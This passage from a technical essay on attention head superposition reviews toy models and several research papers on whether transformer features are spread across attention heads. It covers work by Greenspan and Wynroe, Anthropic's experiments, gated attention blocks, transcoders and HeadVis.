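
The right-hand side is largest when $c = s$, so the right answer always wins. For a 3 and a 4, $s$ is 4 + 6 = 10, and the logits are as follows:

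| Answer | (1,1) | (1,2) | (2,2) | (1,3) | (2,3) | (1,4) | (2,4) | (3,3) | (3,4) | (4,4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its sum, $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Logit | 0 | 19 | 36 | 64 | 75 | 84 | 91 | 96 | **100** | 96 |

The right answer gets 100 and the runners-up get 96. For some other pairs the lead is only 1, but multiplying all the logits by 10 makes it at least 10. (The two vocabulary tokens that are never an answer can have a negative logit throughout.)

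To implement this, a head has to attend equally to both signal tokens. One of its dimensions carries the token's code. Averaging the two codes gives $s/2$, which the output weights multiply by $4c$ to produce the $2cs$ term. The other dimension carries the same constant for every signal token and produces the $-c^2$ term. A single head with a d_head of 2 can therefore solve the task, and so can two heads with a d_head of 1, one carrying the code and the other the constant. The answers' vectors lie on a parabola here and on a circle in the earlier construction for narrow heads. Both work because no answer's vector is inside the shape formed by the others.

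Even the narrowest heads in the post could therefore work without the orderings. Training may well have found the orderings anyway, as the co-author says it did, but readers can't check because the post plots only the wider model. Some of the narrow models learned to split their attention. Equal attention would be an especially tidy version of this, though it's unclear whether any of them came close to it.

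Whether the narrow model is in superposition depends on what counts as a feature. If the presence of each signal token is a feature, the model has four features and only two dimensions. These features aren't very sparse, since each token appears in 7 of the 16 signal sequences (about 44%). But the construction above can also be described as carrying a single variable, $s$, that takes ten values. Chan gives a similar example with a library, where "is this book in English" is one of many sparse features, while "language" is one variable that every book has. Even if we count four features, the crowding comes from the small number of dimensions and not from the division into two heads, because a single head with a d_head of 2 would be just as crowded. This is what Greenspan and Wynroe called bottleneck superposition, rather than the hierarchical kind they were trying to demonstrate.

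## What has later work found about features spread across heads?

In the January 2024 update that cited Greenspan and Wynroe's post, Anthropic studied crowding between heads by deliberately giving a model fewer heads than behaviours. Adam Jermyn, Chris Olah and Tom Conerly started with five attention behaviours, each with its own head, and trained a model to fit them into two heads.

### Five behaviours in two heads

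Each of the five original heads has a random, fixed OV matrix. Each training example has random numbers for each token and a random attention pattern for each head. The correct output is the sum of the five heads' outputs, passed through a ReLU. The smaller model receives the five attention patterns and learns a single two-by-five table of mixing weights. It uses this table to blend the five attention patterns into two and the five OV matrices into two.

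Let $A_i$ be the attention pattern of behaviour $i$, $V_i$ its OV matrix, $m_i$ its column in the mixing table and $x$ the numbers at each token. Before the ReLU, the two heads together write

$$\sum_{i,j} (m_i \cdot m_j)\, A_i\, x\, V_j .$$

The terms with $i=j$ are the five behaviours that the model should reproduce. The other terms are interference, which carries behaviour $j$'s information along behaviour $i$'s attention pattern. An interference term disappears only if its two columns are at right angles, and five columns in a plane cannot all be at right angles to each other. The model therefore has to drop some behaviours or accept some interference. The same trade-off applies to the features in *Toy Models of Superposition*.

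Jermyn, Olah and Conerly plotted the five columns as points in a plane and found a geometry that strongly resembled the one in that earlier paper. This depended on the OV matrices being sparse (mostly zeros). With dense matrices, they tended not to see signs of superposition. This is likely because an interference term affects only a few outputs when the matrices are sparse.

This is superposition in the strict sense, because the model represents more behaviours than it has heads. But the experimenters imposed the shortage of heads, and they supplied the attention patterns instead of having the model learn them. The mixing weights can also be negative, whereas a real head's attention weights are always positive. The experiment therefore shows that heads can hold features in superposition, but not that ordinary training causes them to. It also leaves out the competition for attention that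 Greenspan and Wynroe's preference orderings rely on.

### Pulling the heads apart

Mathwin and colleagues, in *Gated Attention Blocks*, tried to separate features that are spread across heads. They trained a new attention layer, with twice as many heads, to reproduce the outputs of an already trained one. Each new head has a gate for every pair of source and destination positions. The gate multiplies a number computed at the source by a number computed at the destination, limits the result to between 0 and 1, and scales the head's attention by it. A training penalty is larger for two half-open gates on the same pair than for one open gate, which encourages the layer to use only one head for each pair.

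Their main experiment used a four-head layer trained on five of Anthropic's OV-incoherent rules. They counted a rule as belonging to one head if the model still ranked the right completion first after they zeroed any combination of the other heads. Four of the five rules passed this test, and the fifth depended on all four heads. In the eight-head gated layer, each of the five rules belonged to a single head. The method also worked for three rules in two heads and for four rules in three heads.

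The original layer clearly distributed one of its rules across heads. It is much less clear that this was superposition, because Anthropic's July 2023 construction handles many such rules with two heads, and this layer had four. Mathwin and colleagues did little to compare the gated layer with an ordinary eight-head layer or a gated layer without a penalty. The extra heads alone might have separated the rules.

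They warn that the method may miss the kind of interaction Greenspan and Wynroe describe, because the penalty applies to heads that share a source and a destination, while H0 and H1 usually attend to different tokens. This may be too pessimistic, because in a one-layer model with one-hot embeddings and no positional information, a gate depends only on the two tokens it connects. H0 attends to a 3 in some sequences and H1 does in others, so both need an open gate between 0 and 3. The penalty would apply to both gates even in sequences where only one head uses its gate. Nobody seems to have tried the method on this task.

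A commenter described a harder case with three heads and three jobs, where each job has to carry as much information as two heads can hold. Heads 1 and 2 could do the first job, 2 and 3 the second, and 3 and 1 the third. The model would have too few heads, since the jobs together need the width of six. Giving each job its own pair of heads would make the model easier to understand, but each job would still use two heads on the same pair of positions, so the penalty would be no lower. Mathwin and colleagues agreed that their method doesn't cover this case.

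### Evidence from language models

In *Progress on Attention* (2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues reported several attempts to find attention superposition in real language models. They first tried to train a layer with many simple heads to imitate an attention layer. They found some interpretable heads but couldn't get the training to work well, so they moved on to multitoken transcoders. These also imitate an attention layer, but use its attention patterns instead of learning their own.

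A multitoken transcoder computes a set of feature activations at each source token. It then moves each feature's activation to the destination tokens using that feature's own fixed blend of the original heads' attention patterns. A decoder turns the features that arrive into an output. The transcoder is trained to match the original layer's output while keeping few features active.

Jermyn and his co-authors trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. They then trained a version in which each feature had to use a single head's attention pattern. At the same error, this version usually needed two to four times as many active features per token (L0) as the unrestricted one. Its features were also harder to interpret and more often attended between tokens that seemed unrelated.

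The comparison is good evidence that useful features draw on several heads, but it doesn't show that heads are in short supply. If two heads do the same job, a feature that uses both will fit better than a feature that uses one, even when there are enough heads. Many of the features that performed induction (continuing a pattern from earlier in the text) had nearly identical blends of attention patterns, drawn mainly from known induction heads. The number of features doesn't establish a shortage either, because each feature carries only one dimension of information, and a single broad behaviour such as copying can therefore show up as many features. Jermyn and colleagues called the result a "moderate update" towards attention superposition, which seems about right.

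They also looked for features that extend across layers, using sparse autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct a model's activations from a small number of active features. They trained one on the values that heads read from source tokens in layer 4, another on those in layer 10, and a third on both layers together. The joint autoencoder needed about half as many active features as the two separate ones combined to reach the same error.

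Jermyn and colleagues regard this as significant evidence of cross-layer representations. We would also expect roughly half if both layers read mostly the same features, since the separate autoencoders count a shared feature twice and the joint one counts it once. Heads in both layers read from the residual stream, the running vector at each position to which every layer adds its output. A feature that persists in the stream from layer 4 to layer 10 can show up in both sets of values, even if the two layers use it for unrelated purposes. So the result shows that the layers share information, but it is weaker evidence that heads in different layers work together on one behaviour.

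In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how many heads a feature uses. In each layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, they replaced the 12 original heads with about 6,000 tiny heads, each of which writes in only one direction. At each token, 64 of the tiny heads are active. For each tiny head, they counted how many original heads it took to account for 90% of its output.

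| Original heads needed | Share of tiny heads |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 1/2 |
| 2 | about 1/4 |
| 3 | about 1/8 |
| more than 3 | about 1/8 |

According to the paper's main text, about 25% of the units are spread across multiple heads, which matches the table only if "multiple" means three or more. Counting every unit spread across more than one head, as an appendix does, gives about half. Both figures measure only distribution across heads. For example, one of the tiny heads performs induction for the word "you", and its output comes almost equally from two original heads that both perform induction. This looks more like two heads performing the same task together than like a layer with too few heads.

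He and colleagues also found something like the elimination in Greenspan and Wynroe's model. They trained tiny replacement heads for Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model, and three of these together identify the first number in "36+62=". One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. Each head leaves several possibilities and the combination leaves one, as with the answers that H0 and H1 raise. But He and colleagues don't report that the original heads divide the task this way or rank the numbers they attend to.

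A replacement layer may compute the right output differently from the original layer. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, avoid some of this problem by splitting each of the model's own weight matrices into a sum of pieces that each read one direction and write one direction. Training favours sums in which only a few pieces matter on any given input. The model also has to keep working when the method removes any combination of the other pieces, including combinations chosen to do the most damage.

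Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. In the attention layer they studied most closely, every query and key piece (the parts of the QK circuit) spanned more than one head. They note that weights in several heads are only weak evidence of a shared computation, so they tested one behaviour directly. One head in this layer puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and researchers would normally call it the "previous token head". They found that a single query piece drives attention to recent tokens in this head and in others. Removing that piece sharply reduced this attention in every head that had a lot of it, while removing any other query piece made no visible difference.

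This is the best causal evidence so far that one attention behaviour is spread across several heads of a language model. The heads seem to read mostly different information from the previous token, which might let the layer copy more information than one head could. That would be a good reason to spread a behaviour across heads, but it isn't superposition. Bushnaq and colleagues make the same distinction, reserving the term "attention head superposition" for layers that implement more computations than the heads they use for them.

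### Why heads share work without a shortage

*Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?* (Nguyen, Bair and Kolter, 2026) gives a simple reason why the training objective doesn't prevent a model from dividing one behaviour between heads, even when heads aren't in short supply. In the paper's simplified model, three heads each assign a coefficient to each of three features, and the prediction depends only on each feature's total. If the best total is 1, the loss is the same whether the heads contribute 1, 0 and 0, or a third each, or 2, −1 and 0.

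They proved that gradient descent from very small random weights nonetheless puts almost all of each feature into one head. Each feature is equally likely to end up in any head, independently of the others, so the three features end up in three different heads only 6 times in 27, or about 22% of the time. In the remaining cases, at least one head carries almost nothing, even though there were enough heads for each feature to have its own. At least one other head carries several features, which makes it polysemantic without any superposition.

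The proof depends on features that are fixed in advance and weights that keep them separate, so it doesn't predict what larger models do. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* reports more varied results from transformers trained on sequences with several independent hidden factors. In these models too, the task fixes only the heads' combined contribution. Some heads specialised in one factor, some worked together on one, and some contributed to several. The outcome depended on the process that generated the sequences, the number of heads and the course of training.

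Greenspan and Wynroe's task leaves a similar freedom, since a single head can solve it if it is wide enough. Other tasks require two heads. *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation* (2026) cites a proof that no single head followed by a linear readout can compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Replacing the linear readout with a neural network removes this limit. Shlegeris's four-string task has the same structure as XOR, and its solution used two heads. A task like this would have suited Greenspan and Wynroe's argument better. Even so, a model that uses two heads for one function has distributed that function, while a shortage of heads would require more functions than heads.

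Adhikari's model of the Mary-and-John task is a similar case. Its first head attends to the two positions where the names are first mentioned, almost regardless of which names they are, while what its second head attends to depends on the order of the names. Adhikari also trained a model with two layers of one head each, which performed about as well. Its second head relied on information gathered by the first, and accuracy fell by nearly 100% when Adhikari removed that information from the second head's queries. The task seems to need two attention steps, which can happen in parallel or in sequence. Neither model has more behaviours than heads, and Adhikari doesn't report a preference ordering in either.

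### Single heads and the missing real example

By 2026, Anthropic's researchers were more cautious about the evidence from language models. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) suspect that some features extend across heads but say they have "no confirmed example in a real LLM". They want to see a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head but clear when several are viewed together. They also doubt that earlier toy models, including Anthropic's own, capture something that happens in real heads. The 2025 paper had ended by saying the team was more confident that attention superposition exists. Jermyn worked on both papers.

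HeadVis is a tool for examining what a head does across a wide range of text. One of the heads that Luger and colleagues studied in Claude Haiku 3.5 was already known to help the model track line width. They found that it also connects the pieces of long words that the model splits into several tokens, and the two halves of years such as 1776. The three functions form separate clusters in the head's activations, so the head is almost certainly polysemantic.

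A head can do three jobs without being in superposition, because it can write in many directions and so keep the jobs apart on its own. A neuron writes in only one direction, so the rest of the network has to use other neurons to distinguish its meanings. Luger and colleagues haven't determined whether this head keeps its three jobs apart on its own.

Another head looked confusing for a different reason. In a passage about Zambia, it attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to an apparently irrelevant "a". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that position, and the later head tends to connect places that don't belong together. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced attention to the "a" from 0.87 to 0.08. Someone looking only at the tokens might have mistaken the pattern for part of something spread across several heads in the layer.

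In *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, Greenspan and Wynroe hoped that other researchers would look for their mechanism in language models, and suggested searching for pairs of heads whose QK circuits behave similarly but whose preference orderings are reversed. They expected the search to be messy, and thought it would require a better understanding of how hierarchical and bottleneck superposition interact. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have reported such a pair or published a replication of the toy model.

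It isn't clear how common preference orderings are in single heads. Greenspan and Wynroe thought that real heads often attend to the most interesting token present and ignore the rest. Luger and colleagues treat it as an open question how often a head follows a rule like "attend to A if present, otherwise B". They analyze one pair of tokens at a time, so they can't detect competition between source tokens. Multitoken transcoders can't explain such competition either, because they take the original attention patterns as given. Under these methods, two heads with reversed orderings could look like duplicates, since both attend strongly to the same tokens when each appears alone. Their attention would differ only in texts that contain two of those tokens.
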